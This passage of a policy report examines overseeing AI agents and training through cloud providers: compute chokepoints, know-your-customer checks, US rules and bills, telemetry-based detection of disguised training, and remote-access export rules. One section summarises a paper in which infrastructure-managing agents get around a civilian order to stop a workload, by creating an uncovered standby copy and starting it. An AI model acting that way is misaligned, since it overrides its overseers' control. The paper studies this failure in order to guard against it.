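|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on a small open-weight model | One gaming GPU | Every seller of such GPUs, before purchase | No |
| One agent on a leading open-weight model | About 16 H100s, or a hosted copy | Every company that hosts the model or rents out the GPUs | No |
| 10,000 agents on a mid-sized open-weight model | 500–4,000 H100s | Every company with enough free GPUs | Only if they act together or one government directs them |
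| Any number of agents on the strongest closed model | The developer's GPUs | The developer | Yes, until another model catches up |

The four-month lag is an estimate of how long the chokepoint lasts for the strongest model. An operator who can wait may get similar ability from an open-weight model, but one whose rivals already have the newer model may not be able to wait. The developer also depends on its own suppliers, so a cloud company that cut off Anthropic could also cut off operators who use Anthropic's models but have never dealt with that cloud company.

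### When the customer is a state

Governments also rent compute, and most would have to rent it from foreign companies. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, describe how a state could lose control of computing it relies on even if it keeps its legal powers and owns the chips. By their definition, capture occurs when the lawful authorities cannot carry out a control function they have declared essential, such as allocating compute or stopping a workload, and have no independent way to restore it. A provider could cause this by refusing the state's orders while keeping full control of the machines.

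Sahoo and Shenk distinguish dependence and exposure from capture. A state is dependent if one of its means of control passes through the system it is trying to govern. It is exposed if some plausible failure would leave it with no independent alternative. Neither condition amounts to capture while the provider obeys. Capture begins only when an order fails to take effect by its deadline, or its effect does not last, and the state has no independent way to correct this.

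The paper is mainly about a state that lets AI agents manage its computing infrastructure, and refusal by a provider is only a comparison case. The model has five agents with separate duties, including scheduling, cyber defence and keeping services running. A civilian authority has ordered a dangerous workload to stop. No agent can restart the workload alone from the normal starting point, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can. In the simplest case, two agents restart it while following their own rules. The scheduler labels the workload critical and creates a standby copy that the stop order doesn't cover, and the agent responsible for continuity starts the copy.

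These results come from hand calculations for one invented system, so they show that such a failure is possible under those rules, but not how often it would occur. The argument about providers has even less support, because the model doesn't include a provider that refuses. It rests on the definition and on the fact that a company with physical control can switch off a customer. Unlike an ordinary customer, a state can compel a company within its jurisdiction or seize machines on its territory, although seized machines are of limited use without staff, software and access to the model. Dependence is therefore most serious for a state whose provider and hardware are both abroad.

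Suppose a ministry runs its agents on a hosted model and wants a backup in case the provider refuses service. It could save a copy of an open-weight model and reserve 16 H100s elsewhere, for about $384,000 a year at $2.74 per GPU-hour. By Sahoo and Shenk's standard, the backup is independent only if the first provider cannot disable any part of it, including the login system, power, network and staff. A second cloud would fail this test if it rented its GPUs from the first, as cloud companies sometimes do, so the ministry would have to trace each contract back to the company that physically controls the machines.

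## Verifying who the customer is

Before a provider can refuse someone, it has to know who is behind an account, and the name on the account may belong to a reseller, a shell company or an employee. Banks face the same problem and use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which have become the model for most proposals to identify compute providers' customers.

### The steps of a check

For compute, the procedure has seven steps:

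1. The regulator or provider sets a threshold, the amount of compute above which the checks apply.
2. The provider collects the customer's identity and, for a company, the names of the people who own or control it (its beneficial owners).
3. It compares these details with identity documents, company registers and sanctions lists.
4. It watches for changes, such as a new owner or a sudden jump in use.
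5. It keeps records of what it checked and decided.
6. It reports certain customers to the government.
7. It refuses or cuts off customers who fail the checks or whom the law bars.

The threshold largely determines how thorough the other steps can be. With a high threshold, a provider can investigate its few very large customers in depth, but with a low one or none, it has to check thousands of small accounts quickly and cheaply.

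### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a high threshold because it targets the training of frontier models, meaning highly capable models that could be dangerous. It suggests starting at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. This would have covered only a handful of models at the time, and the customers training them could have afforded the paperwork, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

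A provider could apply this threshold by multiplying the GPU-hours in its billing records by the speed of the chip. Egan and Heim recommend warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches 100% without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few surprises, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more, and anyone who needs thousands of GPUs usually has to negotiate with a sales team first.

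The checks are demanding. A company would supply proof of incorporation and lists of its directors and board members. Key staff and beneficial owners would give their date of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. The provider would also ask what the compute is for and who else will use it. It would then report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs of high risk include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, or requesting much more compute than today's leading models need. A director's affiliation with a research institute in a country of concern is a cruder sign, because many honest scientists have such affiliations too.

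To protect privacy, Egan and Heim would let the provider see the hardware ordered and the hours used, but not the customer's code or data. These privacy limits don't restrict what the provider may ask the customer.

A new unit in the US Department of Commerce would handle the government's part. It would design the rules with industry, investigate companies, penalise deliberate violations and order providers to pause or stop service. Egan and Heim worry that officials would know less than the firms they regulate, so they want outside experts involved to prevent regulatory capture. They also want export rules to bar above-threshold sales to companies on the Entity List, a US list of restricted foreign parties, unless the seller has a licence. They prefer this to a ban on all Chinese cloud customers because a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, but nobody can recall exported ones.

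Egan and Heim mostly leave inference aside, but in a footnote they consider an AI agent that seeks compute to copy itself, and say that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. Their threshold would not ensure this. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the 16 H100s that can run a leading open-weight model perform at most about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in a month, or 0.2% of the roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's training. Their suggestion of a second tier, with light checks on all cloud customers and full investigation only above the threshold, is more relevant to agents.

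### Cost and effect in banking

US banks have to identify customers and their beneficial owners, scrutinise risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. It comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and covers more than know-your-customer checks. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, so the US estimate is nearly 180 times as large.

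Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the law's reporting rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money across days and accounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. This history is good evidence that penalties change what banks do, but much weaker evidence that KYC reduces crime, since banks can file more reports without stopping any money laundering.

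Shell companies remain a problem for banks and would be one for compute providers. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so no complete official record shows who owns American shell companies.

Banks also benefit from international coordination. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes common standards and names countries that fail to apply them. Egan and Heim recommend a similar body for compute, because customers could otherwise move to a country without checks.

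### The 2024 proposed rule

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the US government's plan for verifying cloud customers to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, partly through cloud services. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to check customers' identities (Executive Order 13984). The work stalled when industry objected. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 revived it and added a requirement to report on AI training.

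The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out the resulting proposal, which had no compute threshold for identification. US providers would have to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, even for a free trial. They would have to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because commenters convinced it that verifying them would be too burdensome. The proposal required much less information than Egan and Heim wanted, but from far more customers.

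The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. This would include GPU rental, but probably not an agent's use of a ready-made hosted model.

A separate part required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commerce Secretary would decide later which models counted, so the definition could include any sufficiently large one. Allison and Triolo list what a report would contain, including the expected compute, the dates of the training run and the customer's security practices. Much of this is known only to the customer, so the provider would often be passing on claims it could not check. But it could not avoid the duty by refusing to look, because the Bureau's definition of knowledge included wilfully avoiding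 the facts.

According to Clifford Chance (2024), providers would also have to certify their programmes every year and could face civil or criminal penalties. The Secretary could order providers to restrict or close the accounts of a foreign person, or of customers from a whole country, if there was a record of abuse.

Many commenters objected to the cost, which would be hardest for small providers to bear. A $20 customer check would cost more than the $8.22 price of three hours on an H100 at $2.74 an hour. A compliance officer who costs $150,000 a year would take 5% of the revenue of a provider with sales of $3 million, but only about 0.05% of Quake AI's revenue at its recent rate. (The $20 and $150,000 are illustrative.) In response, the Bureau let each provider design checks to suit its size and risks, and offered exemptions to those with good safeguards against abuse.

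Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. A buyer who needs tens of thousands of GPUs has limited choice, because five US companies own about 71% of the world's AI chips. An operator who needs 16 can leave easily, and might only have to move to the same provider's foreign subsidiary, since the Bureau did not count such subsidiaries as US providers.

Allied governments had their own reasons for concern. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo propose that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported. Allies would probably accept this more easily, but it depends on an international agreement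 that nobody has negotiated.

No final rule has followed. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, according to a presidential notice on GovInfo, the US government's document site. The revocation removed the basis for the AI-training reports, but the notice still lists Executive Order 13984, so the basis for customer identification seems to remain. In July 2026, however, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the trade-related rules on the Commerce Department's agenda, and the cloud rule was not among those pending, completed or withdrawn. The proposal therefore looks dormant, though its absence from a summary does not prove that the department has abandoned it. Some providers will have to investigate ownership anyway, because the November 2026 export rule depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster's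 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### Permission to report

Congress has since considered a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect a foreign adversary of renting their GPUs. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), US law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government. A provider that shares such a suspicion therefore takes a legal risk.

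Accounts of the bill conflict. Its co-sponsor John Moolenaar said it would require providers to verify their users' identities, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes it as a KYC mandate. But the official title recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* refers only to "exceptions for notifications" about specified foreign entities, which fits Gottheimer's description. The two congressmen announced the bill on 26 June 2026, and it was introduced in the House four days later as H.R. 9546.

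Voluntary reporting costs little and leaves the judgement to staff who know the customer. Its weakness is that the providers most likely to report are those that already check. A provider that never verifies anyone has little to report, and one that earns a lot from a suspicious customer has a reason to keep quiet. If that customer brings in $1 million of profit a year, a provider that reports it under a voluntary scheme gives up the profit, and there is no penalty for staying silent. If reporting were mandatory and the regulator uncovered one concealed case in ten, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to make silence the worse financial choice.

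Mandatory reporting has the opposite problem, because a provider that fears a fine will report anyone who looks suspicious. If ten of 100,000 customers intend serious harm, and a risk profile matches nine of them and 1% of everyone else, the provider would report about 1,009 people, of whom about 1,000 would be innocent. Officials would need enough staff to sort through the reports, and the innocent customers would lose some privacy for nothing.

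A sensible compromise would require providers to identify their customers and keep records, make reporting mandatory only in narrowly defined cases, and let providers decide whether to report other suspicions. They would still need the legal protection in Gottheimer's bill for those voluntary reports.

### A start-up, a reseller and a split order

A start-up that rents eight H100s for 30 days pays about $15,800 and can run between 20 and 160 agents, on the earlier estimates. Even at full speed, those GPUs would need about 80 years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training took, so Egan and Heim's full checks would never apply to the start-up. Under the 2024 proposal, an American start-up with American owners would give its contact details, but nobody would have to verify them. If a foreign founder owned 30%, the provider would have to verify that founder's identity. Five foreign investors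 with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, but the provider would still have to verify any of them who exercised substantial control.

A reseller might have 300 clients that each use eight H100s. The provider sees one account with 2,400 GPUs, which would reach half of the GPT-4 threshold in about seven weeks and all of it in a little over three months. The provider would then investigate the reseller, which may be a respectable company, although none of its clients is anywhere near training a frontier model. If one client runs harmful agents, the provider can't detect this from the account's total use, because that client accounts for only a third of 1% of it.

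So the reseller has to do the checking. The 2024 proposal treated US resellers as providers in their own right and let them adopt their supplier's programme to save money. It would presumably also cover the AI start-ups that now rent out surplus servers. Foreign resellers would need their own programmes. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, a US provider would have to act against misuse through a foreign reseller and, in some cases, end the relationship within 30 days.

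This arrangement also lets a reseller withhold its client list from a supplier that may be a competitor. But the supplier then relies on the reseller to check customers properly, so it should inspect a random sample of the reseller's files. If a tenth of the files are missing or false, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those.

A buyer who splits an order across providers is harder to find. Suppose a regulator requires checks on any account with more than 200 GPUs, and an operator wants 500 H100s, enough for 10,000 agents on short tasks. If the operator rents 100 from each of five providers, no account reaches the threshold, even if all five are in the same name.

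| Customer | Threshold of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations per account | Threshold of 200 GPUs per account | What would identify the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with 8 GPUs | Misses it | Misses it | Light checks on every account |
| Reseller with 2,400 GPUs and 300 clients | Catches the reseller after three months, but not the clients | Catches the reseller at once, but not the clients | Checks by the reseller, with inspections |
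| Operator with 100 GPUs at each of five providers | Misses it for more than six years | Misses it | Comparing customers across providers |

A developer could split a training run in the same way. A run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would exceed the GPT-4 threshold by half, but each fifth of it would reach only 30% of the threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning. Egan and Heim argue that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections. Splitting is therefore a serious inconvenience for someone training a frontier model, but a fleet of agents does not need such a cluster and can be split with almost no inconvenience.

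To detect orders split between them, providers would have to compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing this, though US agencies have said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to be a problem. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would catch an operator who used the same name five times, but not one who set up five shell companies and paid five people to pose as the owners, unless the providers also compared payment sources or IP addresses.

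### Identity and intent

Even correctly verifying a customer's identity doesn't establish how the GPUs will be used. A person with a clean record can rent them to commit fraud, a thief can use a verified customer's key, and an agent can do something its operator never intended. Providers can ask what the GPUs are for, but checking the answer means examining the workload, which raises separate technical and privacy problems.

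ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the government's aim but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Other commenters objected more specifically that skilled attackers would evade the identity checks. Some certainly would, with stolen documents or hired front men. But the Bureau of Industry and Security was also concerned that after an attack, hackers quickly move to replacement servers and investigators cannot tell who they were. If a provider has no reliable identity on file, a banned customer can return within minutes under another email address. If the provider has checked identities properly, the same person needs a new identity to return, and investigators have a name or at least a forged document to start from. Providers lose this advantage with customers who identify themselves only by a crypto wallet.

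## Working out what a customer is running

Reading a customer's code and data is the most direct way to find out whether they are training a model, serving a chatbot or running agents, but providers generally promise not to do this without permission. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use data they already hold to identify the type of workload and the amount of compute it uses.

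### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles similar to those of airlines, which have to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to people who break the rules. As a securer, a provider guards its buildings and keeps customers' data apart to prevent model theft. As a record keeper, it stores details of who rented which machines and when, which helps investigators trace an incident. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are who they claim to be and are running what they claim to run. As an enforcer, it limits or stops service to customers who break the rules.

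Record keeping is the easiest role for providers, since they already do it for billing and maintenance. Ordinary security measures probably stop opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. As verifiers, providers can probably recognise large training and inference jobs, but they can't tell which data a customer trained on or which safety tests it ran. Trusted execution environments might eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

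A provider can close a customer's account, but it can't stop one specific model without seeing the customer's code or data. This limitation matters for enforcement against agents. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. According to the paper, a provider could not yet do this without inspecting the workload or stopping everything the customer was running.

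The scheme also works badly when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or have close financial ties, because both may gain from a false report. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and direct inspections by the regulator.

### What providers can measure

In six interviews in 2023 and 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect technical data about their clusters and servers to improve their services. None of the signals in this table requires reading the customer's data.

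| Signal | What a provider can infer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of GPUs, and the network between them | Whether the customer could train a large model | Whether the customer is doing so |
| Hours of use | With the GPU count, the most compute the customer can have used | How much of it went to one job |
| Traffic between servers | Which servers share a job and how they divide it | What the job is for |
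| Traffic with the internet | Whether the job runs mostly on its own, like training, or answers outside requests | What the requests contain |
| Power draw | How hard the GPUs are working, and whether the load has the regular rhythm of training | Which job is responsible, if several share a meter |
| Use of each GPU's processor and memory | Whether the load is steady, as in training, or varies, as in inference | Whether a varying load comes from a chatbot, an agent or something else |

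Billing data are the hardest to fake, because a customer can't use GPUs it hasn't rented. Customers can change their patterns of power use, traffic or utilisation, but this usually slows their work. Utilisation is also difficult to measure on "bare metal" rentals, where the customer controls all the software on a physical machine.

Numerical precision, the number of bits a GPU uses for each number, is a weaker signal. Low precision helps distinguish AI from most scientific computing, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it unlikely to separate training from inference reliably, since developers have also trained large models at low precision. Watching for changes to a model's parameters in memory would be more direct, because training updates them repeatedly. Providers can't do this yet, but the paper rates it as feasible within three years.

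### Adding up the compute

Compute accounting, as Heim and colleagues call it, measures the size of a job rather than its type. The provider multiplies the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use (utilisation) and the time in seconds. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 30 days perform:

1,000 × (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

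This is a tenth of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the EU AI Act and a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the revoked US order of 2023. Other cluster sizes scale in proportion:

| H100s at 40% utilisation | FLOP in 30 days | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 months | 8 years |
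| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 days | 29 days |

A provider with only billing records can assume 100% utilisation to get an upper limit on a customer's compute. For 1,000 H100s over 30 days, the limit is 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about twice that at 8-bit precision. If the limit is below the threshold, the provider doesn't need to measure anything else. If it is above, whether the customer actually crossed the threshold depends on the assumptions used. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If each chip's peak speed is taken as 989 trillion operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough for the same duration and utilisation.

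Providers also need to track the rate of use. Suppose a developer rents 4,000 H100s from each of four providers in turn, for three weeks each. Each provider counts about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold, although the whole run uses 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Any of them could work out from the rate that the customer would cross the threshold in 73 days. Heim and colleagues add that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would have to spread the next one across more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each of them.

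The EU's AI Act now presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains. The model's developer, not the company that rents out the GPUs, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

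The threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> has had no legal force since January 2025.

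Crossing either number doesn't prove that a customer has trained a large model. If 10,000 H100s served a chatbot for a month at 40% utilisation, they would also perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To tell training from serving, the provider has to classify the workload.

### Recognising training

Researchers usually work out what a customer is running with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Heim and colleagues cite one that identified AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers had mostly created the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

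Three experiments from 2026 test the harder case in which the customer disguises training as something else. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including ordinary training, disguised training, inference and non-AI work such as rendering. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them.

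In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, the H100's successor. They made 930 five-second recordings of genuine work, covering 17 models and 25 non-AI workloads, and 680 of disguised training.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for signs of training in the power drawn by a whole data centre. About once a second, training alternates between heavy calculation and a lull while the GPUs exchange results. Their method tracks this rhythm even as its speed changes. They tested it on simulated power data, because companies keep real measurements private.

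| Experiment | Main result | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy; 3.1% of other work mistaken for training | 43–87% detected when new to the classifier | – |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected when new to the classifier; at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% slower training, across all four disguises |
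| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes; 87% within a day | 93% more compute for the same result |

Large training runs seem hard to hide. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, partly because the GPUs have to exchange data. Their lowest scores were for single-GPU disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Concealment also has a physical limit. Training needs extra computation for each text token, which uses much more energy unless the developer trains less.

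Cost is a further deterrent. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours, which cost about $19 million at $2.74 each. A 93% penalty would add about $18 million. But Kimpson and colleagues measured that penalty on a model with only 30 million parameters, so the cost for a large model could be quite different.

The right sensor depends on who might cheat. A cloud customer can't normally alter the provider's readings, so built-in telemetry is enough. The hardware's owner could forge that telemetry or replay readings from a harmless job, so a regulator checking the owner needs either tamper-resistant chips or its own meter. A probe on every GPU would require access to the machines and probably people on site. One meter for the building is more practical, but it can't show which customer is responsible. In the simulations, one job took 90% of the AI workload's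 peak power, so a public cloud with hundreds of unrelated customers would probably be a harder test.

The building's meter detects training only indirectly, by its rhythm, and large batches of inference can have a similar one. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that a customer is training a model.

### Why agents are harder to recognise

None of the three experiments treated agents as a separate category. Their classifiers would at best label an agent's workload as inference, which would clear the customer of secret training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that current compute governance covers training and is becoming incomplete, because models gain ability from extra inference, such as longer reasoning or repeated attempts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference and warns that training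 and inference may become harder to distinguish as their designs converge.

An agent's model does the same arithmetic as a chatbot's. An agent with a GPU to itself might produce a recognisable pattern of bursts, with pauses while it waits for a web page or program. But an efficient operator fills those pauses with other work. As Kimpson and colleagues explain, inference software adds and removes requests at every step, which blurs any regular pattern. Even if the pauses were visible, they wouldn't distinguish an agent from a chatbot, which also pauses while its user reads and replies.

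The size of a rental doesn't help much either. On the earlier estimates, two H100s can serve up to 40 agents, and two GPUs are far too few to attract attention under a training threshold. An agent is even harder to spot when it uses a hosted model. If a company rents 1,000 H100s and serves the equivalent of 20,000 agents, one agent is 0.005% of the load, and the GPU owner would see no difference if it stopped.

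Knowing that a customer is running an agent would also be of limited use to a regulator, because most agents are harmless. The regulator would want to know what the agent is doing, and GPU measurements don't show that. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the closely related task of using the high-level data that providers collect to determine whether an inference workload involves malicious cyber activity.

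### Who can see what an agent does

Other companies see more than the GPU owner does. The company that hosts the model handles the text, and tool providers, such as email services, banks and websites, see the agent's actions.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| GPU owner | The customer's account, GPUs, hours, power use and traffic volume | The text, the number of agents and their tasks |
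| Hosted-model company | The account key and the text of each request and reply, including the tools the agent chooses and the results it gets back | Who is using a shared or stolen key; steps the operator sends to another model |
| Tool provider | The account the agent uses, its actions, and their time and network address | The model and the instructions behind the actions |

Suppose an agent emails 5,000 fake invoices. The GPU owner sees only a server under normal load. The company hosting the model could read the instructions and drafts, but the operator might describe the job as ordinary billing. The email service sees thousands of similar messages from one account, which is probably enough reason to block the account, but it may not know whether a person, a script or an agent sent them.

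If the operator runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs, no outside company hosts the model. The GPU owner normally has no permission to read the text the model takes in or produces, and the tool provider sees only the actions that pass through its service. This is the largest gap in what anyone overseeing agents through infrastructure can see, and the duties in *Governing Through the Cloud* don't close it. They apply to the GPU owner, who sees the least of an agent's behaviour, and leave out hosted-model companies, which see the most.

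Companies can fill some of the gap by comparing records after an incident. The email service has the network address that sent the invoices. If the agent's program runs on the rented machine, the address belongs to the GPU provider, whose records show which account was renting the machine at the time. If the program runs on the operator's laptop and only the model is on the rented GPUs, the address leads to the laptop. Investigators might never learn which GPU provider was involved unless they examine the laptop.

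### Choosing how much to see

A provider can limit itself to billing records, add technical measurements or read the customer's text. Each step gives it more evidence but reduces the customer's confidentiality. Billing records are enough for compute accounting, and technical measurements can identify most training. Judging an agent's purpose usually requires reading the text, which may include passwords, medical details or trade secrets.

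Technical measurements can expose private information. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no code, text or parameters, and one sample a second gives little detail. Faster sensors can expose more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from processors to recover a model's design and parameters. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a regulator could choose a slower probe. A slower probe would probably expose less, though Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

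The rules can also limit who receives the data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep detailed measurements to themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects most customers' privacy, but the government then depends on providers' judgement.

False alarms involve a similar choice, because anyone using a classifier can adjust the threshold for flagging a customer. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers. At their false-alarm rate of 3.1%, a provider that checked 1,000 innocent customers once would flag about 31. If only 20 of those customers had enough GPUs to train a large model, and the provider checked only them, it would probably flag one or none.

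Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so checking a data centre in each one with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the evidence over time. Their test raised a false alarm in only three of 2,000 simulated day-long runs without hidden training. But this delays detection, so the test takes hours to detect some disguised runs, and it misses a few.

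Heim and colleagues outline a procedure that limits both intrusion and errors. The provider first lists the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model, and ignores customers who don't use them. It verifies the identity of the remaining customers, asks them what they are running and uses a classifier to check their answers. When the result is uncertain, staff investigate further. If an innocent job looks like training, the provider therefore asks the customer about it before reporting them or cutting them off.

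This procedure would miss nearly all agents at the first step, because they don't need such hardware. Extending it to every small customer would produce many more false alarms and still wouldn't identify what the agents were doing. For agents on rented GPUs, a provider would probably do better to keep accurate records of accounts, machines and network addresses, and to search them when a victim or tool provider complains. It would have to keep the records long enough for victims to discover the harm, since a company that discovers a fake invoice after 60 days gets no help from a provider that deletes its records after 30.

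## Licensing remote access across borders

A provider may need a government's permission to rent out GPUs even when it knows who the customer is and has no objection to the workload. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until November 2026, the restrictions covered shipping a chip but not renting out time on it, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could use one in Malaysia over the internet.

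### Why renting was not exporting

US export rules apply to hardware, software and technology that someone sends across a border or passes on abroad. A customer who logs in to a remote server may receive none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the rules. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

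The opinion left a serious gap once the government restricted the chips themselves. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed, and asked for comments on cloud access but did not restrict it. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS guidance in May 2026 confirmed that this applies wherever the subsidiary is (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A seller therefore needed a licence to supply a server of H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore office, but the office could rent the same server from another Singapore firm without one.

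The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the parameters of some closed models. Industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

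### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than redefining renting as exporting. Anyone who exports them, sends them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to give a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from Macau or a D:5 country.

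As in the 2024 proposal on customer checks, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable or deliberately failing to look into it. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It therefore covers a Singaporean or Irish subsidiary of a company based in Beijing. A foreign company with a small Chinese shareholder probably isn't covered, but the shareholding is a reason for the operator to check who controls the company.

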